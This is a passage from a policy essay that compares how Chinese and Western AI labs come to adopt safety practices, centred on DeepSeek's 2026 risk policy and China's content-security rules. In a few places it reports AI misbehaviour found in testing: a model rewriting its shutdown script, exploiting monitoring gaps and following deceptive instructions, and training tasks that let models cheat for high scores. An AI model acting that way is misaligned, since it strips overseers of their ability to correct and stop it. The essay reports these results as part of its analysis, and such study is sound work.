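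Shanghai AI Laboratory uses the framework itself. Its researchers tested about 20 models, including DeepSeek's, Alibaba's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and later published an update, F1.5, covering newer ones. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter, Import AI, that the first results "rhyme" with findings from Western labs, so at least one senior person at an American developer has read the Chinese work closely. Tsinghua describes the report by Chen and colleagues on a web page as "adopted by international AI safety institutions" but does not name any of them.

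DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 may show the Shanghai framework's influence on a company. Its red lines and three tiers resemble the Shanghai team's lines and zones, and its four named risks all appear in the Shanghai framework. Both documents name only chemical and biological weapons, while the EU Code's similar list also includes radiological and nuclear ones. This is slight evidence, and DeepSeek differs from the Shanghai team in setting its tiers by reference to other developers' models.

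The industry's own commitments are less encouraging. The AI Industry Alliance's revised commitments, which came out in July 2025, the same month as Chen and colleagues' report, contain no thresholds or halt conditions. Chinese companies had expert advice on both, in Chinese, from one of the country's best-known laboratories, so they did not need to read a Western policy to know about them.

### What Concordia AI counts

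Chinese safety research has grown quickly. Concordia AI found about six papers a month on the safety of advanced models in the middle of 2023 and nearly 15 a month in the following half-year. Its July 2026 edition of *State of AI Safety in China* counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The exact rate of growth is uncertain because the earlier figures are averages and the later ones are for single months.

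The 2024 edition also sorted papers by subject. Alignment, the attempt to make models behave as people intend, was the most common subject. Interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, was rare, partly because many Chinese researchers studied smaller models that Concordia AI did not count. Earlier evaluations had concentrated on toxicity, bias and content security, but the survey also found growing attention to power-seeking and to chemical and biological misuse.

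The research Concordia AI counts looks familiar to Western readers partly because of how it was selected. For the 2024 edition, Concordia AI included only papers about frontier models, used the British summit's definition of frontier AI, and adapted its categories from the American researcher Dan Hendrycks. It left out work on the security of model weights, data and development facilities, which the word 安全 also covers. The survey shows that a large body of Chinese research resembles Western research, but not that this research is typical of Chinese work on 安全.

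Concordia AI also identified the groups behind the papers. In 2024 it looked at the last two or three names on each paper, where senior authors usually appear, and counted a group as important if the same person was listed there on at least three papers. It found 11 such groups. The 2026 edition lists 28, 20 of them at universities. Shanghai AI Laboratory helped write about one paper in ten.

### Who can stop a release?

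Most of the people who write Chinese safety papers do not work for companies that sell AI models. Only eight of the 28 groups are outside universities, and Shanghai AI Laboratory is presumably one of them, which leaves at most seven in companies. Shanghai AI Laboratory trains its own models, but far fewer people use them than use DeepSeek's or Alibaba's. ByteDance appears in the 2024 survey, but Concordia AI left it off its map of Chinese research groups because the employees who had done the relevant work were in the United States.

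The companies' own safety teams seem small. CMLKevin and Sun estimate that each of the main Chinese developers has only five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction. Their estimate is informal, drawn from knowing lab employees, and may leave out staff who handle content security. If it is roughly right, the ten researchers that ByteDance's new department wants to hire would alone make up a large safety team by Chinese standards.

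CMLKevin and Sun describe small teams that lack the influence they could have if managers listened to them. Chinese labs buy practice tasks for training their models, and a badly designed task lets a model earn a high score by cheating. Two thirds of the tasks that Xiaomi released with its MiMo v2.6 model reportedly leaked information that made such cheating possible. Employees told CMLKevin and Sun that their labs put too few people on the problem, because project leaders wanted senior researchers to improve the models' abilities and did not think repairs were worth the delay. If safety staff struggle to get time for repairs that would also make the models better products, they will probably find it even harder to delay a profitable release over a danger that has not yet appeared.

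Western safety staff also have limited power. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and the responsible AI staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had no authority over products. But employees can put pressure on a company even without a formal veto, and an employer that depends on scarce researchers has to take some notice. Thorbecke writes that OpenAI and Anthropic face pressure from staff who reportedly worry that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely.

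Independent organisations add to that pressure in the United States, where METR and similar non-profits employ specialists who can criticise developers without risking their jobs. Such organisations are much more constrained in China. The essayist Nick Corvino, quoted in EconoTimes, describes independent Chinese safety researchers as having "basically no money". Foreign charities must register an office in China or send their money through a Chinese partner. Corvino argues that these rules and the shortage of donations favour researchers at established institutions. Private testing firms can survive without donations if they have paying customers, but the most likely customers are the developers themselves.

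Senior Chinese researchers have more influence through the state. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* profiles three of the scientists who have spoken most about safety. Two headed state-backed laboratories, and the third was a professor at Tsinghua. One of the three, Zhou Bowen, now also chairs the working group that drafts national AI safety standards. To explain the second version of the national safety framework, the internet regulator's website published a commentary by Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory, where Zhou also works. China Daily reports that Wang called the new emphasis on keeping AI under human control a "major leap".

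A Chinese professor may have more influence over a future national standard than over next month's model. If the standard becomes compulsory, companies will follow ideas from the research community because the law requires it. Professional influence would then have made labs alike without their safety staff gaining any authority.

### Is a shared literature enough?

Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, makes a good case that the shared literature matters. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, an interview with him, describes a growing number of Chinese researchers working on the same dangers as their Western colleagues, including loss of control. It also describes national standards that explicitly cover catastrophe. On this view, companies should follow once they have the same evidence, because a dangerous model is dangerous in both countries. A little over 16 months passed between the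 Shanghai framework and DeepSeek's policy, which is not very long for an idea to spread from a laboratory to a company.

Others doubt that the papers reveal much about what Chinese institutions believe. *My assessment of the Chinese AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Chinese scientists know which words will get a paper published in the West, so a statement in a paper does not mean that China's intellectual elite takes it seriously. This may be true of some papers, but it is a poor explanation for the Shanghai team's work, since testing 20 models in seven areas takes far more effort than including the words reviewers want to see.

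People can read the same papers and draw different conclusions, which is a more persuasive reason to doubt that a shared research community makes labs alike. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) reports that many people in China find warnings of an AI catastrophe remote and Western, and suggests that Beijing might simply switch off a rogue AI and shut down the internet. Anyone who trusts the state to do this will see less need for a company to spend months testing for loss of control.

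The companies' leaders may differ from safety researchers in a similar way. In jacquesthibs (2026), *Trump on superintelligence*, a Western observer gives his impression that Chinese AI companies now expect AI as capable as humans but not AI far beyond them. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", although the Shanghai framework treats uncontrolled AI research as a danger. American developers also want AI to do AI research, and several list it as a severe risk in their policies. Those policies commit them to test for it, while Zhipu has published no framework.

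Mistral is the best evidence that a shared research community is not enough to make labs adopt the same safety practices. Its founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, so they had the education, contacts and careers that the normative mechanism requires, and they faced no language or political barrier to the safety literature. Mistral also signed the Seoul commitments, yet it has published no safety framework. If founders with this background did not bring the practice with them, there is little reason to expect papers and conferences alone to spread it to labs in Hangzhou.

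## How can the three mechanisms be told apart?

DeepSeek, a lab in Hangzhou, published a twelve-page safety policy for severe risks on 3 December 2026. The four risks it covers resemble a European list, the committee in charge resembles a Chinese legal requirement, and DeepSeek, like several rivals, takes account of what other developers have released. Someone could therefore cite the same policy as an example of government pressure, copying or professional influence.

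Similar safety practices at two labs don't show which mechanism is at work, because all three produce them. Suppose two labs both test whether their models would help someone make a nerve agent. A regulator may have asked both for the test, one lab may have read about it in the other's policy, or both may have hired chemists who learned it in the same place.

The economist Charles Manski described a general version of this difficulty in 1993 and called it the *reflection problem*. Someone who does not know how mirrors work cannot tell, from watching a person and their reflection move together, which one causes the movement. Similarly, members of a group may behave alike because they influence each other, because they were already similar or because they face the same circumstances. Researchers often cannot separate these causes using only data on the members' behaviour.

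### Why researchers found so much copying

Mizruchi and Fein (1999), in *The Social Construction of Organizational Knowledge*, showed how often researchers had overlooked the problem. Among articles in leading journals that cited DiMaggio and Powell, they found 26 in which researchers had tried to measure at least one mechanism. Researchers had measured copying more often than coercion or professional influence, and only two of the articles covered all three.

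The evidence for copying was often weak. A researcher would count how many organisations in an industry had adopted a practice, find that the rest became more likely to adopt it as the number grew, and call this imitation. But the late adopters might have been responding to a regulator or a large customer who had come to expect the practice, or they might have hired managers trained to use it. The number of earlier adopters would predict adoption in these cases too, so a study that measures only copying attributes to copying the effects of anything else that spreads at the same time.

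Mizruchi and Fein thought part of the reason was the researchers' own profession. American organisation theorists tended to pay less attention to power and to prefer accounts in which managers assess an uncertain situation and choose a response, which copying fits better than coercion does.

Researchers can easily repeat the mistake with AI developers. Anyone can download two safety frameworks, compare the wording and check which came out first. Coercion is harder to observe when it happens in private, as in the 2026 meetings between Chinese officials and AI companies about export restrictions, and companies rarely announce which new employee brought which idea. A researcher who relies on published documents will therefore probably overestimate the role of copying.

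### Explanations that need no institutions

Labs may also act alike without copying one another, because their models have become dangerous in the same way. This explanation fitted Z.ai's delayed release fairly well. DeepSeek also had warnings about its own model. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (October 2026) reported a Chinese safety group's finding that the company's latest model had stronger controls than earlier ones but could still disable software meant to shut it down, exploit gaps in monitoring, and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks.

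DeepSeek itself had commissioned tests from Concordia AI. According to its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), Concordia AI designed, ran and interpreted the tests, agreed its fee in advance, and gave DeepSeek no power to change the findings. ChinaTechNews reports that the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. A company with that result has a good reason to test models without guardrails before it publishes their weights, whatever its rivals or regulators do.

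A shared hazard explains what labs worry about better than it explains how they respond. DeepSeek could have responded to the shutdown result by retraining the model, delaying its release or keeping its weights private. If several labs faced the same problem and all chose the same unusual solution, the hazard alone would not fully explain the similarity.

Competition could also make labs alike. *Fears grow over companies' use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026) reports that regulators and national authorities worry that companies are exposing themselves to risk by adopting cheap Chinese models. If corporate customers share that worry, a Chinese developer could win business by publishing a safety policy. Investors may want one too. Digitimes, a Taiwanese technology news outlet, quotes Sarah Sun of the AI Governance Exchange, a Singapore non-profit, as saying that American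 developers publish risk reports partly to support fundraising. DeepSeek may have had a similar motive, since the newspaper that published Liu's report on the policy had covered a large DeepSeek fundraising two weeks earlier.

Commercial interest could even favour restrictions. A company that withholds the weights of its best model can still sell access to it, but if the company released them, rivals could host the model and charge less. A safety rule that keeps the weights of the strongest models private may therefore appeal to staff who care only about revenue.

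### What each explanation predicts

The next table lists evidence that would help distinguish the explanations. These patterns are tendencies rather than strict rules. For example, a company may act before a law exists because it expects one.

| Explanation | Timing | Wording | Audience | Who drafts the policy | What happens when the pressure stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coercive | Near a legal deadline or an official warning | The regulator's terms, categories and minimum numbers | Regulators, courts, state customers | Lawyers and compliance staff | The company drops or thins out what nobody requires any longer |
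| Mimetic | After an admired developer publishes | The other developer's phrases and arbitrary choices, including ones that fit badly | Peers, press, anyone who compares companies | Managers working from another company's text | The company follows when the developer it copied changes course |
| Normative | After specialists arrive or their community agrees on a method | Terms and citations from research and professional standards | Other safety specialists | Safety researchers and outside experts | Staff defend the practice and take it to their next employer |
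| Same hazard | When the company's own model becomes dangerous | The company's own test results, with little shared phrasing | Users, and people who must defend against misuse | Engineers who ran the tests | The practice continues until the danger falls |
| Competition | When buyers or investors start to ask, or a rival gains from the practice | Promises about reliability and access | Customers and investors | Product and sales staff | The practice fades once it no longer wins business |

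A document from OpenAI illustrates the coercive pattern. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that the company set out how its safety, security and transparency work matched the European Code as enforcement approached. The article appeared two days before the European Commission could begin to fine developers, and the timing, wording and audience all fit coercion. But OpenAI had published its first safety framework in 2023. European law probably explains why the company wrote the new account, but it cannot explain why the company began the work described there.

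Evidence about who drafts a policy and about what happens when pressure stops is more useful than evidence about timing, but harder to obtain. Companies seldom disclose who drafted their policies, and an observer may have to wait years for a law to lapse or a famous rival to change its practices.

### DeepSeek's policy

The *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary* describes the company's policy as an internal framework for finding, measuring and reducing severe risks throughout a model's life. The policy covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. *Harmful manipulation* means using AI to persuade or deceive people on a large scale. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model, and includes a model that copies or improves itself.

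DeepSeek judges a model's risk by its abilities, how it tends to behave, what resources it can use and where people will run it. Liu gives the example of a model that can deceive people but has no inclination to, which DeepSeek treats differently from one that has both the ability and the inclination. The company therefore plans separate tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do and whether the safeguards work.

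The policy's tiers depend on comparisons with other developers' models. For each risk, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading models that companies offer only as a service. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) points out that the company classifies each risk area separately rather than using an overall benchmark ranking. A model could therefore reach the highest tier for hacking even if it is unremarkable at chemistry.

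A model in tier L1 is weaker than the strongest open-weight model in that area. DeepSeek may offer it online and publish its weights once it passes the usual safety assessments. A model in L2 matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the leading closed ones. Before publishing the weights of an L2 model, DeepSeek must compare the model's risks with its red lines, put safeguards in place, and consider releasing the model in stages.

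L3 models match or beat the leading closed models. DeepSeek can publish their weights only if the analysis shows a sufficient gap between the remaining risk and the red line, and the company records that gap internally. If the risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, replace the model with another version or remove the dangerous ability.

The system's red lines are meant to stay fixed, but its tiers change with the market. The press accounts mention red-line analysis only for L2 and L3, so DeepSeek might be able to publish a model with a dangerous ability under the ordinary L1 procedure if another developer had already published a stronger model.

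DeepSeek approves open weights separately from its website and its *API*, which lets other companies' software use a model. It does so because it can filter questions and answers on its own servers, but the published weights do not include those filters. DeepSeek must therefore test every model it plans to publish in all four areas without the filters. A model may be acceptable as an online service but not qualify for an open release.

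The guardrail-free tests may still underestimate the danger, because they remove outside filters but leave the model itself unchanged, and someone who downloads it can also retrain it. Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI deliberately retrained the model to bring out dangerous biological and hacking abilities. The accounts of DeepSeek's policy don't mention a requirement to do this.

An *AI Science and Technology Ethics Committee* oversees the policy and must approve the release of any L2 or L3 weights. Its members, of whom there must be at least seven, including a chair and two vice-chairs, come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee can invite outside experts when necessary. ChinaTechNews adds that DeepSeek requires a model's evaluators to be organisationally independent of the people who manage its release. It also reports that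 future *model cards*, the documents published with a model, must list the risks assessed and explain the decision to release.

Most of these decisions depend on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits. DeepSeek also does not commit to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin for L3 models. Because the policy leaves a good deal of freedom to the people who later apply it, the origins of its structure are easier to study than the origins of any particular decision.

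### Where the parts could have come from

For almost every explanation, there was a suitable event shortly before DeepSeek published the policy. The start of European fines, China's third safety framework, its draft export controls and Moonshot's filtered model all came between August and October. Liu mentions two Western examples from the last weeks of November. OpenAI revealed that it had paused training of an internal model to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. Concordia AI published its tests of DeepSeek's model in the same period.

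DeepSeek can hardly have designed the whole policy in response to events in late November. Its work on these risks may also be much older. Digitimes repeats a *South China Morning Post* report that the company had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks, apparently by September 2025. The report relied on unnamed sources and gave no details of the tests. If the report is right, the events of autumn 2026 may explain why DeepSeek published a policy then, but not why it started to look for severe risks.

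The four risks and the vocabulary are the best evidence of European influence. DeepSeek notes that these dangers are called either "systemic" or "frontier" risks, and chooses "systemic". American developers usually say "frontier", while "systemic risk" is the legal term in the EU. DeepSeek also traces the risks to models' "high-impact dual-use capabilities", a phrase that combines European and American legal language. The EU's AI Act uses "high-impact capabilities" to define systemic risk, and "dual-use" was the term in President Biden's executive order.

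Even this wording need not have come directly from the EU. Concordia AI had used "systemic risk" in the title of the assessment that DeepSeek commissioned, and its staff know European policy well. DeepSeek could have picked up the term from them without being under any legal pressure to adopt it. DeepSeek also left out radiological and nuclear weapons, which a company trying to show full compliance would be unlikely to do.

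Concordia AI's influence on the red lines is clearer. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek refers to the red-line categories in version 2.0 of the framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory. This reference is much stronger evidence of a professional source than the similar tiers and risks alone. Concordia AI also worked directly with DeepSeek, testing its model at the company's request. But this does not show that Concordia AI helped write the policy, and a company may cite a respected framework mainly to impress readers.

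The ethics committee points most clearly to Chinese law. Its name closely follows the language of the April 2026 ethics rules, and China's general research-ethics rules of 2023 also call for at least seven members and a chair. But DeepSeek has the committee decide whether to publish the weights of a model that might help hackers or escape control, a job those rules do not describe. Western developers have internal safety bodies that do similar work. DeepSeek may have set up the committee for legal reasons and used it for a purpose it learned about elsewhere.

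DeepSeek may have taken the idea for its tiers from other developers' policies. In OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies, the clauses about competitors are conditions on the companies' own thresholds, while DeepSeek's policy begins with the comparison with competitors. Moonshot's "absolute frontier" rule is closer to DeepSeek's approach, and it came less than six weeks before DeepSeek's policy. If DeepSeek copied the idea, it may well have copied it from Moonshot, a Chinese rival.

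The tiers also have a precedent in professional research. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) for judging an open model by its *marginal risk*, the danger it adds to what people can already do with existing technology. DeepSeek's comparison with the strongest open-weight model applies much the same reasoning. A third possibility is that DeepSeek wanted to keep releasing models as good as its competitors' open ones, in which case L1 is a convenient rule for a business built on open weights.

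The separate approvals and guardrail-free tests are the weakest evidence of which mechanism was at work, because anyone who understood that filters stay on the server when a model's weights are published could see the need for both. They do show that somebody adapted the policy to DeepSeek's business rather than translating an American document, since most American developers rarely publish the weights of their best models.

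### A worked example

*Bayes' rule* is a method for revising the probability of an explanation given evidence. We can use it to show how much a conclusion about DeepSeek depends on which evidence we count. The numbers below are invented, because nobody has measured how often each mechanism produces policies with these features.

The calculation starts with the assumption that each mechanism is equally likely to have been the main cause of the policy, so each begins with a probability of one third. The next step is to estimate how likely each clue would be under each mechanism. For example, 0.6 for European wording under coercion means that we would expect such wording in six out of ten policies that were mainly the product of coercion. With $M_i$ for a mechanism and $E_k$ for a clue, the rule is:

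$$P(M_i\mid E)=\frac{P(M_i)\prod_k P(E_k\mid M_i)}{\sum_j P(M_j)\prod_k P(E_k\mid M_j)}$$

The top of the fraction is a mechanism's starting probability multiplied by the likelihood of each clue. The bottom is the sum of these products for all the mechanisms, so the results add up to 100%.

| | Coercive | Mimetic | Normative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording close to the EU's | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Citation of Concordia AI's red lines | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
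| Tiers set by rivals' models | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Product of the three | 0.024 | 0.072 | 0.036 |
| Resulting probability | 18% | 55% | 27% |

Copying comes out well ahead, but almost entirely because of the tiers. Without them, the products are 0.12, 0.12 and 0.18, and the normative mechanism leads with 43%, against 29% for each of the others. Two analysts who agreed on everything else would therefore disagree about the main cause if one saw the tiers as a sign of copying and the other thought they were uninformative.

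The answer changes again if we add the ethics committee as evidence. Its name and form fit Chinese rules so well that we might give it a likelihood of 0.8 under coercion and 0.2 under each of the other mechanisms. Coercion then becomes the most probable mechanism at 47%, followed by copying at 35% and professional influence at 18%. We can make any of the three the most probable by choosing which evidence to use from the same document.

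Leaving out an explanation also inflates the probabilities of the others. Suppose we add competition to the original calculation as a fourth possibility, with likelihoods of 0.3 for the European wording, 0.3 for Concordia AI's red lines and 0.6 for the tiers. If all four start equally likely, copying falls from 55% to 39%, and competition comes second with 29%. Mizruchi and Fein found this mistake in the literature, where a researcher who had measured only one mechanism could hardly conclude that another was responsible.

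Multiplying the likelihoods also assumes that the clues are independent once we know the mechanism, but they may not be. If DeepSeek learned the European vocabulary from Concordia AI, then the wording and the citation overlap as evidence, and the calculation counts some of the evidence twice. Adding more clues can therefore make the result look more certain than it is.

A deeper problem is that the calculation treats the mechanisms as mutually exclusive, with probabilities that add up to 100%. But DeepSeek could have set up its committee because of Chinese law, taken its red lines from Concordia AI and followed Moonshot on the tiers. The 55% is the probability, given the invented numbers, that copying was the main cause, not the share of the policy that DeepSeek copied. It would be more sensible to ask, for each part of the policy, whether DeepSeek would have included it if one particular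 pressure had been absent.

I tentatively think that law explains the committee's form and professional influence explains the red lines, but I'm not confident what explains the tiers.

### A study that could separate them

No published study seems to have tested all three mechanisms on Chinese and Western AI developers. The earlier interview studies each covered one country, Guo and Zhang looked only at governments, and Singer did not set out to compare coercion, copying and professional influence.

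A better study would follow every major developer in the United States, China, Europe, South Korea and the Gulf month by month, starting before Anthropic's first framework in September 2023. It would record when each developer adopted practices such as halt conditions, outside testing or system cards. It would need to include companies like Mistral that adopted few of them, because a sample of adopters cannot show what prevents adoption.

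The researchers could then estimate the chance $h_{ip}(t)$ that developer $i$ adopts practice $p$ in month $t$, if it has not already done so:

$$\ln h_{ip}(t)=\alpha_p+\beta_1 C_{ip}(t)+\beta_2 M_{ip}(t)+\beta_3 N_{ip}(t)+\beta_4 D_i(t)+\beta_5 K_i(t)$$

The term $\alpha_p$ allows some practices to be more common than others, and each $\beta$ measures how strongly a pressure is associated with adoption. $C$ represents the legal duties and official warnings that apply to the company. $M$ is the number of prestigious developers that have already published the practice, and $N$ measures the company's ties to safety specialists, such as staff trained in the same groups or experts it has hired. $D$ is how dangerous the company's models are, and $K$ is demand from customers and investors.

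Measuring $D$ properly would matter most. Developers choose their own tests and report them differently, so an independent tester would need to give every model the same hacking, biology and loss-of-control tests. If developers tended to adopt safeguards soon after their own models reached a certain score, regardless of what rivals had published, the shared hazard would be the main explanation.

Such a study would still have a small sample, since there are perhaps a few dozen developers worth including, and the pressures on them often rise together, as they did in the autumn of 2026. Changes that affected only certain companies could help somewhat in separating these pressures. For example, if the outside evaluations that Illinois has approved become compulsory, researchers could see whether developers exempt from the law adopt them too. They could also look at which companies weakened their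 pledges after Anthropic revised its own in February 2026, and whether companies that had hired safety staff from Anthropic were slower to do so.

Textual evidence would help if researchers looked for shared arbitrary details, such as odd testing intervals or repeated mistakes, rather than general similarity. Coders should compare passages without knowing which company or country they came from, and should decide in advance what counts as borrowing.

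The researchers would also need to interview the people who drafted the policies. They could ask which documents the drafters used, who requested each clause and what the company removed. Drafters may prefer to remember acting on principle rather than under pressure or from a rival's template, so the researchers should check their answers against dated drafts and internal messages. For DeepSeek, a draft from before April 2026 would be particularly useful. If that draft already gave a committee the power to block the release of open weights, the Chinese ethics rules could not explain that power, although they could still explain the committee's name.

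## Why might China's content-security duties make practice differ despite a shared literature?

Chinese and Western safety researchers read many of the same papers, but a Chinese developer must show the internet regulator that its chatbot will not produce forbidden content. American and European developers face no comparable test at home. If preparing for the test uses staff and data that a lab would otherwise have devoted to severe risks, labs with the same knowledge could do quite different work.

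### How shared pressures can keep organisations different

DiMaggio and Powell wanted to explain why organizations become similar, and most later researchers also looked for similarity. Beckert argued in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited* (2010) that this had made the theory one-sided, because each of the three mechanisms can also create or preserve differences.

Coercion makes institutions alike when a powerful outsider wants its model copied and local people can put it into practice. The United States, for example, imposed democratic reforms on Germany and Japan after the Second World War. Colonial powers, however, gave their subjects different political rights from people at home, so their power kept the two sets of institutions different. Even a determined outsider may fail if people who get money and influence from existing institutions defend those institutions.

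Professional training can spread a foreign model too. After the Second World War, American occupiers supported a small group of German economists who opposed cartels, some of whom later helped draft Germany's antitrust law. But professionals in different countries can see the same problem differently. Beckert cites Frank Dobbin's finding that France, Britain and the United States organised their nineteenth-century railways differently, despite similar starting conditions, because their policymakers had different ideas about regulation. A foreign practice may also fit badly with local institutions, which is a sensible reason to reject it even if it works well abroad.

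When managers are uncertain, their willingness to copy a foreign practice depends partly on whether people at home will accept it. In the early twentieth century, German lawmakers attacked a proposed estate tax based on Britain's as culturally alien, but said little about its economic effects. Beckert added competition as a fourth mechanism of isomorphism. Competition makes companies more alike when they sell similar products on price, but it can also push them into separate niches.

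Beckert concluded that differences between countries should last where domestic rules have powerful defenders, where people in different countries understand the problem differently, where a foreign practice lacks legitimacy or clashes with existing institutions, or where those in power prefer to be different. He admitted that these conditions were still vague. This is a weakness, because a theory that can explain both convergence and divergence explains very little unless researchers state the conditions before looking at the outcome.

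A company also has some choice about how to respond to pressure. Christine Oliver, in *Strategic Responses to Institutional Processes* (1991), wrote that an organisation can comply, seek a compromise, avoid the demand, defy it or try to change it. She expected organisations to comply when the law backs a demand, when they depend on whoever makes it and when it suits their own goals. She thought resistance more likely when several parties make incompatible demands.

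On Oliver's account, a Chinese lab should take its content duties more seriously than a voluntary promise about severe risks, because the regulator can suspend its product but nobody can punish it for ignoring the promise it signed in Seoul. The lab might still avoid the content duties by selling a service only abroad, or try to change them by joining the committee that drafts them.

In *Adoption of an Organizational Practice by Subsidiaries of Multinational Corporations* (2002), Tatiana Kostova and Kendall Roth studied how one multinational's subsidiaries in ten countries adopted a quality-management practice from headquarters. A foreign subsidiary has to fit both the country where it works and the parent company that owns it, a position they called *institutional duality*. They distinguished carrying out the practice from believing in its value, and described adoption as ceremonial when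 a subsidiary did only the first.

A Chinese lab with foreign customers is loosely comparable to the subsidiaries Kostova and Roth studied. But headquarters can replace a subsidiary's managers, while the foreign researchers and customers who want a Chinese lab to test for severe risks have no such power over it. Local pressures should therefore affect the lab more than they affect the subsidiaries.

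### What the 2023 rules require

The main content duties come from the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through an API. They exempt companies and institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. A lab can therefore train a dangerous model and use it internally without falling under them. The Measures also do not mention publishing model weights.

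Article 4 sets out five duties. Providers must uphold the "core socialist values" and keep out content such as calls to overthrow the state, separatism, terrorism, obscenity and harmful false information. They must prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property and business ethics, and respect other people's health, reputation and privacy. They must also make their services transparent, accurate and reliable, as far as the type of service requires.

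A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, retrain the model to correct the fault and report it to the authorities. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from and how people labelled it. Existing laws on cybersecurity and data set the penalties. Where those laws don't specify a penalty, officials can issue warnings, criticise the provider publicly or order corrections, and they can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

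Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call the result a "dual filing" in *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide by lawyers at Fangda Partners. The provider files its algorithm with the central office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and its generative AI service with the CAC's provincial office.

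An app that calls a model someone else has already filed needs only a simpler registration with the local office. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) lists 1,245 filed services and 955 registered ones as of 31 October 2026. Apps must display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number, which makes an unfiled service easy to spot. In practice, a company therefore has to pass the assessment by the day it wants to launch.

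Registration also spreads the effects of filing. When hundreds of apps run on filed models, they inherit whatever refusals the developers have trained into those models. This is a clear case of coercion making organisations alike, but only within China.

### What the security standard tests

The Measures do not explain how to carry out the assessment. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003) provided instructions in February 2024. Providers were to assess themselves against its requirements, or pay an outside agency to do so, and submit the report when they filed. For an in-house assessment, the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal parts had to sign the report.

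A national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), followed in April 2025 and took effect that November. The T in its number, GB/T 45654, marks it as recommended rather than compulsory, but it is meant to support filing and registration, so a provider that ignores it takes a risk with its launch.

Both documents list the same 31 risks, in five groups that closely follow the five duties in Article 4. Developers must keep all 31 out of the model's answers, and all except the two concerning accuracy and reliability out of its training data. They must reject any data source with more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content, and filter all remaining data. The next table shows the tests in the 2025 standard.

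| What the assessor checks | Minimum size of the full set | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | No minimum | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | No minimum | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | 90% acceptable |
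| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |

Developers also need a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which they update every week. The standard's main text sets the 90% pass mark for answers, while an appendix of reference methods gives the list sizes and most of the other numbers. CSET, which translated the standard, thinks it is unclear how far officials can enforce the stricter parts when companies compete fiercely and update their models often.

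A developer could pass the first refusal test by making its chatbot refuse all political questions, but it would then fail the second, which must include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs. The model has to discuss the political system without criticising it in a forbidden way, which takes more careful training than a crude filter does.

#### Counting the questions

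The standard sets a minimum number of questions for each of the 31 risks, so we can calculate each subject's share of the required questions.

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum questions per risk | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | 50 | 400 | 35% |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 | 40% |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | 100 | 9% |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 20 | 140 | 12% |
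| Inaccurate or unreliable answers in specialised services | 2 | 20 | 40 | 4% |
| All risks | 31 | | 1,130 | 100% |

The standard requires more questions about discrimination than about socialist values, so it is not purely about censorship. The values group also includes pornography, terrorism and false information. Only three of its eight risks are plainly about the political order: subversion, separatism, and harm to national security or the country's image. These three account for at least 150 questions.

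The bank must contain at least 2,000 questions, however, so a developer with a bank of the minimum size chooses the subjects of the other 870. Questions on the three political risks could make up from 7.5% to 51% of that bank. The keyword list gives more weight to values. It must contain at least 1,600 keywords on the values group and 900 on discrimination, and the developer can choose the other 7,500.

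None of the 31 risks is hacking, biological or chemical weapons, or loss of control, so developers don't have to include any questions on these severe risks. A question about making a nerve agent might fit under terrorism, national security, other illegal content or harm to someone's health. Developers must include at least 170 questions in total across those four risks, but none of them has to be about a weapon.

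The 2024 document did mention severe risks. It told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to malware and to biological and chemical weapons. But this passage was in the general provisions, and the assessment covered only the later chapters, so no developer had to report on it. The 2025 standard omits the passage. TC260 now covers those risks in its non-binding governance framework.

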